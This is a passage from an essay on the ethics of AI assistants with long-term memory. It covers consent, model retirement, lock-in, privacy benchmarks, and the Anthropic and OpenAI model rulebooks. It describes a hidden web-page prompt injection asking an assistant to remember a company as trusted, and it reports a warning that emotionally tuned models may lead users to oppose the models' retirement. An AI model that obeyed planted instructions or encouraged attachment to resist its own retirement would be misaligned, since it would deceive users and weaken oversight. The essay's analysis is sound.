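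Limits on storage and use would protect the consultant's friend better than asking for his consent. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes a design that lets users bar particular people or things from long-term memory. The consultant could then get help with her friend's divorce without her assistant recording it for later. *What should AI forget?* (2026) raises the danger that friends or others who get into a user's account may see what the assistant remembers. Her friend might mind that more than anything the provider does.

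### When the provider changes the assistant

In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Her augmented reality glasses label objects, warn her of hazards, recognize her family and help her find her way. An update that changed how the glasses labelled things could confuse her, and if the company stopped supporting them, she might no longer be able to live at home.

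The two researchers hold that nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or take it away because she can no longer afford it. They also want certification to cover both how such a tool normally performs and what happens when it changes or stops working. For Helen, this would mean requiring her informed consent to updates and to discontinuation.

The usual objection is that constant requests for consent defeat their purpose. If the consultant's provider changed something every week, she would receive 52 requests a year from one product and would soon accept them all unread. Some changes also can't wait for consent. A provider that finds a flaw that lets strangers read users' memories should fix it at once, even for users who haven't responded.

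It would make more sense to ask users only about changes that matter to them, such as changes to what the assistant stores, who receives that data or how the assistant picks memories for an answer. But a provider may misjudge which changes those are, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users were distraught. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes a user who had named the model Hugh and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would retire the model in February.

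Some users objected to losing the choice as well as the model. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, quotes people in both languages who asked to be able to select the earlier version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,400 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 10% concerned users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change its models, while 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. These figures cover only posts from the campaign, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT users shared these concerns.

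Consent normally includes the power to refuse, but it is hard to see how each user could have that power over a shared model. One person's refusal would oblige the company to run old software indefinitely. It could also preserve a model's faults, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. For most users, fair treatment would mean long notice, a period when both the old and new models are available, and a way to take their records elsewhere. Helen has a stronger claim, because she can't simply learn to manage with a different product. A company that sells a device to someone in her position could promise at the start to support it for a fixed number of years, and set money aside to do so.

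### When the assistant influences the decision to keep it

Suppose the consultant's provider changes its privacy policy and asks her to accept the new one. She pastes it into her assistant and asks whether it contains anything to worry about. The assistant says no, and she accepts. Her consent now depends on a truthful answer from the product it is supposed to authorize. Batt mentions a related risk, that a chatbot may wrongly tell people that what they write is confidential, and says the company's legal responsibility in that case is unclear.

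The influence can also build up over years. An assistant that usually agrees with the consultant may make her think well of it, and if it shapes how she judges advice, that includes the advice it gives her. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

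Taken too far, this argument would let a company dismiss any complaint. OpenAI could have told Hugh's owner that her grief was only a symptom of the product. People also judge other influences in their lives using values that those influences helped shape. A man who has been happily married for thirty years decides to stay married using values he partly learned from his wife, and nobody concludes that he hasn't really chosen. So circularity alone doesn't make consent invalid. It is more troubling when the influence is hidden and comes from a party that profits from the consultant's consent, because she then can't allow for it as she would for a salesman's enthusiasm.

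A second problem is that leaving gets harder the longer she stays. Suppose that to switch to a rival, the consultant would have to spend one evening rebuilding her records for every month she has used her assistant. After three months, that would take three evenings, and she might do it over a small price increase. After three years it would take 36, so her provider could raise its price or weaken its privacy terms without losing her, as long as she minded the change less than losing 36 evenings. She may accept the new terms willingly enough, but she would have refused them when she first signed up.

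Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, asks what it means to "pay a monthly rent to access part of my (extended) mind". The question still matters on the embedded view, where the AI supports a person's thinking but isn't part of their mind, because a user with no alternative has little bargaining power either way.

### Children and people with impaired memory

Children and people with memory problems may have the most to gain from an assistant, but the usual conditions of consent fit them badly. Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine that Helen has a ten-year-old grandson, Lewis, with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). His device monitors his movements, speech and gaze, recommends what to do next and sends reports to his teachers and family. In the story, his concentration, confidence and schoolwork improve.

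A parent usually consents for a child of Lewis's age. American law requires a parent's permission before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. In the EU, the age is 16 for services that rely on consent, though countries may lower it to 13. But Lewis's parents also receive the reports, so they would be agreeing on his behalf to their own surveillance of him. When he turns 18, there will be eight years of records that he never agreed to. The GDPR gives people a right to erase data that online services collected from them as children. But erasing everything might take away a tool he depends on, so he would need to be able to keep some records and delete others.

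For older children, Singh (2026) proposed a "consent-based partnership" at a hearing of the German Ethics Council, arguing that too much protection undermines young people's trust and stops them from learning to handle AI. Under the proposal, young people would assess their own strengths and vulnerabilities with help from people they trust. That seems right for a fifteen-year-old who already confides in a chatbot. But a ten-year-old can't judge what a record of his gaze might reveal about him in twenty years, even if he can say whether he likes the device.

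Helen raises the question of whether people should have to show that they can consent without their usual aids. Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe a group of people with Alzheimer's disease who did so badly on standard tests that doctors expected them to need full-time care. The patients were living alone in a city and coping, because they had filled their homes with notes, labels and open storage cabinets. The tests measured only what they could remember unaided. Vold and Hernández-Orallo also discuss Dana, a fictional woman with a learning disability who makes bad decisions in her head but decides as well as anyone else when she can draw a Venn diagram.

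These cases suggest that a doctor should assess Helen's capacity to consent while she has her aids. But unlike Dana's Venn diagram, Helen's glasses are made by a company that profits if she keeps them. When she decides about the glasses, she should therefore also have help from notes, family or an independent adviser. She also needs someone to remind her what she agreed to, because she can't use her right to withdraw if she has forgotten that she consented.

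### Opt-in memory and consent tiered by risk

If memory stayed off until the user turned it on, her choice would at least show that she wanted it. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) goes further and calls for explicit consent before a system stores personal information, especially if the information is sensitive or will be kept for a long time. With opt-in memory, some people would miss a real benefit, because someone like Otto might never find the setting. A user's consent would also cover only the product as it existed when she opted in. A user who turned on a list of saved notes in 2024 had not agreed to a background process that combines her conversations and rewrites the result.

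*FORGETMENOT* recommends that consent depend on risk. An assistant could use low-risk memories freely, but would need consent, a password or a PIN for riskier ones. This would reduce the number of requests for consent, and a PIN would stop a friend who picked up the consultant's unlocked phone from getting at the riskier memories. But a PIN might also lock out Helen, whom the memory is meant to help.

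Sorting memories by risk is also difficult, because the risk depends on who is asking. "The finance director dislikes long contracts" looks harmless, but a supplier preparing a bid would pay for it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-term study of a companion agent, cites findings that language models are poor at such judgments. It suggests checking the user's permissions as well as relevance before retrieving a memory. A user might let the assistant bring up a remark about trouble at work only when she is discussing that trouble, but let it use her work schedule for advice about sleep.

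### Cooling-off periods and rules set in advance

European consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days. A similar cancellation period for an assistant's memory would do little by itself, because two weeks is too short for the consultant to learn what her assistant infers or how much she will come to rely on it. A delay would be more useful just before a step she can't reverse. A provider that wanted to use old conversations for a new purpose could wait a month after she agreed, then ask again before starting. The same delay would protect her from erasing years of notes in a bad mood.

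She can also write rules in advance, before she depends on the assistant. In the design from *Forgetful but Faithful*, users set how long to keep each type of information. A command to erase something also removes entries derived from it, so deleting the director's remark would also delete "the client prefers short contracts". The system then issues a "privacy receipt" explaining what it stored, summarized or removed. Such rules would spare her most of the individual requests, and a flattering assistant couldn't talk her out of one unless the software let her change it on impulse.

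Rules set in advance can't cover inferences nobody has thought of, and people's wishes change. Suppose Helen decided, while she was well, that her daughter must never read her records, but now keeps asking her to look things up in them. Philosophers who write about dementia disagree over whether earlier wishes should override what the person wants now. One workable compromise would let Helen relax an old rule with help from someone who has nothing to gain, but never let the provider relax it for her.

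### Reviewing the decision without the assistant

Vold and Hernández-Orallo suggest that removing an AI extender for a planned, temporary period can help people see what it does for them, much as people with hearing loss notice how much they miss when they take out their hearing aids. The consultant could work without her assistant for a week each year, then decide whether to renew. She would have some distance from its advice and would find out which skills she had lost.

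A hard week without the assistant would show that she depends on it, but not that depending on it is good for her. She might miss a harmful assistant just as badly and sign up again with relief. She would learn more if she spent part of the week comparing a few of its old recommendations with the original documents. She might then notice from the minutes that the March meeting never ruled out the cheaper supplier.

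Helen can't safely do this. Vold and Hernández-Orallo note that moving people with Alzheimer's disease away from familiar surroundings often worsens their condition, and taking away her glasses could do similar damage. A relative or independent adviser would have to review the records while she kept using the glasses, which would mean giving up some of her privacy to protect the rest.

### Taking the memory to a rival

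Letting users export their records is the most direct remedy for the difficulty of leaving. If the consultant could move three years of records in an afternoon, her provider could no longer rely on the 36 evenings to keep her from leaving. She can already ask her assistant to list what it remembers and paste the answer into a competing product, but the list may be incomplete.

European law gives her a right to receive the data she has provided in a machine-readable form, and to have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. Regulators interpret this right to cover data that a company observes as she uses its service, but not what the company infers. She could therefore move her diary, but might have to leave behind an inference such as "prefers cautious suppliers". She might be relieved that a new assistant would start without the old one's guesses, but it would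 also have less information about her.

Moving memories also has risks. If the export left out where each entry came from, the false note about the cheaper supplier would look like something Helen had written herself. Two companies would hold the finance director's opinions until she deleted the first copy. Even a complete transfer could leave her with an unfamiliar assistant, because a rival's model would be using the records.

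The right to leave also helps the consultant only if she can get better terms elsewhere. Stronge therefore wants publicly funded and cooperative alternatives, along with assistants that run on people's own devices. A public agency would have no shareholders, but a government has its own reasons to want to know what citizens tell their assistants. The consultant might therefore sensibly prefer the model on her own computer, even if it gave somewhat worse advice.

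## What protections should be built into the assistant itself?

A model running on the consultant's own computer would keep her diary away from a provider, but it could still flatter her, slant its comparison of the bids or put one of her secrets into an email to a client. Encryption and consent forms don't prevent this because they don't control what the model writes. Providers try to control this through training, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow.

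### Two rulebooks

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for Claude, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes as unprecedented. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticize and revise its own responses, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on human feedback alone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. At the top are root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's messages to the model, then instructions from operators (OpenAI calls them developers), then users' requests, and finally guidelines that hints from the context can override. OpenAI has since updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new principles for teenagers and several clarifications, but mention no change to the rules for adults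 that the table compares.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses | The assistant may not steer users toward an agenda of its own, whether by hiding relevant facts or by selective emphasis |
| Independence of mind | Claude should encourage independent thinking, and accept the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection | The assistant should help users with major personal decisions without making those decisions for them |
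| Private information | Privacy is one of several values Claude weighs, and Claude may not help an operator collect users' data illegally | The assistant refuses requests for private information about people, and treats users' private content as confidential by default |
| Limits on operators | No operator can make Claude manipulate users against their interests, demean them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | No operator can override root rules, such as those on privacy, but an operator can override the default rules on honesty and objectivity |

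A slanted summary of the bids fits OpenAI's definition of steering almost exactly. But OpenAI bans steering only when the agenda is the assistant's own, and it gives operators broad freedom to pursue their agendas. In one of its examples, an operator wants to hide that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI approves of Fred saying it isn't sure. Anthropic also lets operators rename Claude and keep quiet about which model they use, but Claude may not actively deny being Claude.

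OpenAI relies more on its contracts. An operator that uses a model to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI can act against the operator's account, but only if somebody catches the violation. A rule that the model itself follows could protect the consultant even if nobody was watching, provided the training worked.

Anthropic also offers a test for manipulation. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, or if she would be upset to find out, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that favored a supplier in exchange for a hidden commission would fail this test even if everything it wrote was true.

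OpenAI illustrates independence of mind with a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. The assistant should ask what changed and when, rather than answer yes. Anthropic's test is whether a person would endorse their reliance on reflection, which allows more delegation. The consultant would probably endorse leaving her meeting notes to Claude, but not the choice of supplier.

Anthropic cannot easily write rules against its own interests. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to someone comparing Claude with a competitor. Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people, except where Claude's own conduct could cause Anthropic legal, financial or reputational harm. That exception leaves Shany's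 question partly open, since an unflattering comparison could damage Anthropic's reputation.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company. If a user with little money asks about upgrading and needs only simple help, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. But OpenAI can rewrite these rules. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* cites OpenAI's change of course on advertising as a warning about companies that regulate themselves.

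### A lawyer's loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe the people they serve more than honesty. A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, usually because that person depends on the fiduciary and can't easily check the work. For example, a lawyer may not take a secret commission from the other side. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies holding people's data should owe similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". The argument seems stronger for an assistant than for a search engine, because the assistant gives personal advice that its user often doesn't check.

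Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. A provider that sells advertising has this conflict. Law firms also want profits, but a lawyer who betrays a client can lose their license.

An assistant also takes instructions from several parties. The Decoder explains that Anthropic wants Claude to weigh instructions from three "principals": Anthropic, operators and users. Suppose the hospital group gives the consultant an assistant and instructs it to report any sign that she is leaking bids. She wants confidentiality, the group wants the report, and the provider wants to avoid a lawsuit. The group would have no reason to pay for an assistant that was as loyal to her as her own lawyer.

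The duty could therefore depend on how the operator presents the assistant. People expect a store's chatbot to promote the store's goods, but the consultant expects the assistant that holds her diary to work for her. A smaller duty could apply to every assistant. It would let an operator limit what the assistant does for a user but not use the assistant against her, and it would forbid the assistant to mislead her about whose interests it serves. Anthropic's limits on operators come close to this.

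Loyalty also doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve what its user wants or what is good for her. The night before a deadline, the consultant may want to hear that her draft is excellent even if it has a flaw. A good lawyer would point out the flaw and let her decide whether to fix it. Loyalty to her doesn't protect the finance director, whose remarks her assistant also stores.

### Who may learn what

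Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity takes account of people like the finance director. It describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The finance director mentioned his dislike of long contracts so that the consultant could use it in her advice. If her assistant repeats it in a draft for his own team, that probably fits those terms. If the assistant mentions it in an email to a bidder, only the recipient has changed, but the disclosure betrays him. The assistant could not distinguish these cases from a "private" or "public" label alone.

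*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test of assistants with memory. The Meta researchers invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave models tasks to do for them. Each attribute was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For instance, a user's illness might belong in a message to an insurer but not in one to a landlord.

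*CIMemories* reports that leading models violated these norms for up to 69% of attributes. Models with lower rates often did worse at the tasks because they also withheld details the tasks required. An assistant that revealed nothing would get a perfect privacy score but couldn't write to the insurer.

The errors also accumulated. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of attributes after one task but 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. It leaked different attributes when given the same prompt again, so the consultant would learn little from one test of her assistant that showed no leak. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they then tended to share everything or nothing.

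The CIMemories benchmark has weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies whether reorganizing an assistant's memories without changing their content reduces unintended use of them. It does not use CIMemories for its main experiments because many of the benchmark's invented memories make sense only together. For example, one profile gives its user's name as Troy Salzar, but later entries call him only "he", so they don't identify him when stored separately. Much of the released data also lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

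The difficulty with separate entries applies to real assistants too. Separating work memories from personal ones would help keep the consultant's fears out of her client emails. But if this also separated "he dislikes long contracts" from the entry identifying the finance director, the assistant might apply the remark to someone else.

An assistant can misapply even harmless preferences. If the consultant likes blunt bullet points, for example, the assistant might use them in a letter of condolence. *BenchPreS* tests whether models leave a user's stored preferences out of messages to other people when social or institutional norms call for it. Models that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more often.

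### Testing for manipulation

When companies publish the rules for their assistants, outsiders can test whether the assistants follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, then used language models to judge how well 16 models followed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with lower marks for avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but anyone can repeat the test when a new model comes out.

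A test like this is better at finding a model that agrees to write a manipulative message than one that misleads through a series of true sentences. In the e-book experiment, the assistants gave flat descriptions of unsponsored books, and a judge who read those descriptions one at a time might have found nothing wrong with them.

Experiments that measure people's choices can detect this kind of steering, but they are slow and expensive, and a provider may replace its model before one is finished. Testing with simulated customers costs much less, though they may not react as people do.

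It also matters whether a test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do. In the large persuasion experiments, models were told to persuade, so the results measure ability. A model could be very persuasive on request and still never try to persuade anyone unprompted. But if a model doesn't try to persuade anyone in a test without such instructions, that doesn't show what it would do for an operator with something to sell. The shopping assistant that used its questions to steer customers did so only when explicitly told to.

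Most of these tests also cover only one conversation. PersistBench, the benchmark the structured-memory paper used instead of CIMemories, does check whether stored memories make a model more flattering. It would take a longer study to find out whether months of small omissions changed the consultant's opinion of a supplier.

### Making the user think first

Even an honest assistant makes mistakes, and its user may accept them without checking. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen et al., 2026) proposes designs that interrupt this unchecked acceptance. In the consultant's case, several AI agents would show her where they disagreed about the bids, and one would act as devil's advocate. She would then have to choose between their arguments, and the system could ask her to justify her choice.

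They distinguish this effort from that of using a slow or cluttered program, which frustrates people without making them think. They accept that effortless answers are fine when someone needs to look up something unimportant. They doubt that adding explanations to answers would help, because a neat explanation can satisfy a user enough that she stops checking. A debate between agents could also fail if the agents ran on similar models and made the same mistakes.

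Xu and colleagues have not tested the design on users. Their figures come from classifying 1,223 research papers on how people use AI. In the most recent period, 67.3% of the papers favored effortless use. These figures describe what researchers write about and don't show whether friction improves people's decisions.

Studies of teaching offer better evidence. *PAUSE* cites a study in which high-school students with access to GPT-4 solved more problems, but did worse than the control group once they lost access. It also cites a study in which students whose AI tutor prompted them to connect ideas and explain their reasoning did better on assessments than students with traditional instruction. So the design of an assistant can matter as much as whether people use one. But those students were there to learn, so the findings may not apply to the consultant, who wants to finish a report.

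In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) see the main danger as unstructured delegation, in which people hand over judgment without settling what remains theirs. They suggest requiring assistants to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and use diverse sources. They also stress source monitoring, the way people keep track of where they learned something. An assistant that named the source of each stored claim would make this easier, and would probably help the consultant more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

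Timing may matter too. If the assistant asked her which bid she preferred, and why, before it showed its own comparison, she would form a view that the comparison hadn't influenced. Answering would take her a few minutes, and asking only before recommendations worth millions would avoid the fatigue that frequent requests cause.

### Who decides how she should think?

In all these designs, someone else decides how the consultant should use her mind. Bye and Kuhlmann object to this in assistants that discourage people from relating to them as humanlike. Such assistants steer people toward short, practical exchanges and away from the long dialogues in which some people think best. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that this most burdens neurodivergent people and others whom institutions already tend to regard as poor judges of their own experience.

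They accept that companies can exploit users by faking affection, and they don't oppose warnings about how a product behaves. They object to companies and regulators treating users' accounts of their own experience as symptoms of confusion, so that disagreeing only seems to confirm the diagnosis. Anyone who overrides a user's judgment should at least admit it, give reasons, weigh the harms and let the user challenge the decision.

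The objection extends to friction. Someone with ADHD might use an assistant because it gets her past the first blank page, and having to justify herself before it helps could stop her from starting at all. The objection also applies to rules that a user can't switch off. OpenAI's ban on relationships that undermine a person's desire for human company is a root rule, so even an adult who understands the risk can't waive it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" (quoted in The Decoder), but also to discourage some kinds of reliance.

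The objection is much weaker against rules that restrain other people. If an assistant refuses an operator's secret instruction to mislead the consultant, it protects her control over her own thinking. She has no reason to want that protection off, and the operator shouldn't be able to turn it off for her. Friction restrains the consultant herself, so it should be a setting she can see and change.

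Delusions are a harder case. OpenAI's root rules forbid the assistant to encourage them, for example by agreeing with a man who thinks newscasters can read his mind. Bye and Kuhlmann's argument raises the question of who decides that his belief is a delusion. But an assistant can decline to confirm the belief without trying to correct him. It does roughly that in OpenAI's approved answer, where it acknowledges what he has noticed and asks whether there were times when it didn't happen. This rule interferes little with his liberty, while agreeing with him could strengthen a dangerous belief.

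### How far training carries over

Rules like these protect the consultant only if models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Providers can't train a model on every situation, so they have to hope that a model trained not to manipulate voters also won't manipulate a consultant who is comparing two bids.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate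 audits. Models may therefore learn more from the reasons for a rule than from examples of obeying it.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most do not. But Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own model, so the consultant shouldn't assume that good behavior in a test will extend to her bids.

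Later training can also undo earlier training. Operators often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own business. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) created 3,000 office-assistant tasks, each with two equally effective responses. The assistant asked before using emails or files from elsewhere in one response, and used whatever seemed relevant without asking in the other. No response contained a privacy violation.

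Models trained on the second set became much worse at judging what to share in unrelated situations. Their accuracy on PrivacyLens, a test with 493 scenarios, fell by 70.2% on average relative to the original models. On CIMemories it fell by about 15%. Models trained on the cautious set lost less than 1.5%.

Real data had a similar, smaller effect. Two models lost 20% and 24% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens after training on conversations that showed empathy, and 17% and 19% after training on customer-support conversations. Training on grade-school math problems made no measurable difference. Scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2% after the empathy and support training, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the problem. A company that tried to make the consultant's assistant kinder could end up with one that repeated her secrets.

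These results are a reason to enforce rules in software wherever possible. If the software never gives a colleague's session access to the consultant's diary, the model can't leak it there, even if its training has badly worn off. Restricting access can't prevent a slanted summary, because the slant is in the model's wording.

### What an outside audit would add

An auditor can see patterns that no single user can. Suppose the auditor gave the assistant 1,000 comparisons of equally good bids, with the two suppliers' names assigned at random. An unbiased assistant would recommend each supplier about 500 times, and chance would rarely shift that by more than about 30. If the assistant recommended the more expensive supplier 600 times, the auditor could be almost certain it was biased, even though the one comparison the consultant sees would look reasonable.

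OpenAI already applies this principle to grading, where identical proofs from students called Mike and Maria must get the same score. But swapping names reveals only a bias toward a name. If an operator told the assistant to stress long warranties, which only one supplier offered, the assistant would favor that supplier whatever it was called. To find that bias, the auditor would need to run the same comparisons with and without the operator's private instructions, which outsiders normally can't see.

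Auditors would also need to test the version people use, and retest it after each update, because Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage privacy while other scores hold steady. They could do most of this testing with invented users. They would learn more about slow changes over months from reading real conversations, but that would give someone else access to the consultant's diary.

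### An operator wants its product favored

Suppose the consultant compares the bids using a purchasing tool that an operator built on a provider's model. The more expensive supplier pays the operator a commission, and the operator tells the model to favor that supplier.

OpenAI allows a store's chatbot to promote the store's own products and avoid mentioning rivals. If the tool carried the supplier's name, the consultant would expect it to favor the supplier and could discount its advice, but this tool presents itself as neutral. Under the Model Spec, an explicit operator instruction can override the defaults on objectivity and honesty, so her protection may depend on OpenAI enforcing its usage policies. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside companies' customization should not bias the model's answers in ways that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

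Anthropic's rules protect her better here, because they don't let operators make Claude manipulate users against their interests. Claude could describe the favored supplier's strengths, but not present a rigged comparison as impartial. If the operator had forbidden a fair comparison, Claude should tell her it can't help with that, even if it doesn't explain why, so she can look elsewhere. She might still not guess that the operator earns a commission. A law or contract requiring the operator to disclose it would give her that information.

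### A web page asks to be remembered

Suppose she asks her assistant to summarize a software company's web page, and hidden text on the page tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Under both rulebooks, the assistant should treat that text as information, not as an instruction. It should summarize the page, leave the company out of its memory, and preferably tell her about the attempt.

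If she clicks a "Summarize with AI" button instead, the assistant receives the same request as though she had typed it. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to forward private emails, and the assistant helps with the article but asks whether the user meant to include the last part. It could ask her the same about the request to remember the company. Neither safeguard stops a plain false statement like the one in the brochure, so the assistant would still need to record where each memory came from.

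### A colleague asks what she said in private

Suppose a colleague joins the project and uses an assistant that can search the consultant's notes. He asks what the client wants, and then what she really thinks of the finance director.

Under contextual integrity, whether the assistant should share information depends on the context it came from. Suppose a user learned that a client prefers short contracts while doing work she now shares with a colleague. The assistant can probably tell him. But if she wrote her opinion of the director in a diary, for herself, OpenAI's rules treat that opinion as confidential by default, even though she never marked it private.

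The assistant should give the colleague the same reply whatever her diary contains, such as that it doesn't discuss anyone's private notes. If it refused only when it had something to hide, he could infer that she wrote something awkward. If it said she has no opinion, it would be lying to him. OpenAI permits lying only as a last resort, mainly to protect something explicitly marked confidential, and Anthropic lets Claude decline to answer but not deceive. The colleague could ask her himself instead. If he also administers the account, however, he may be able to export her stored memories without asking the assistant.
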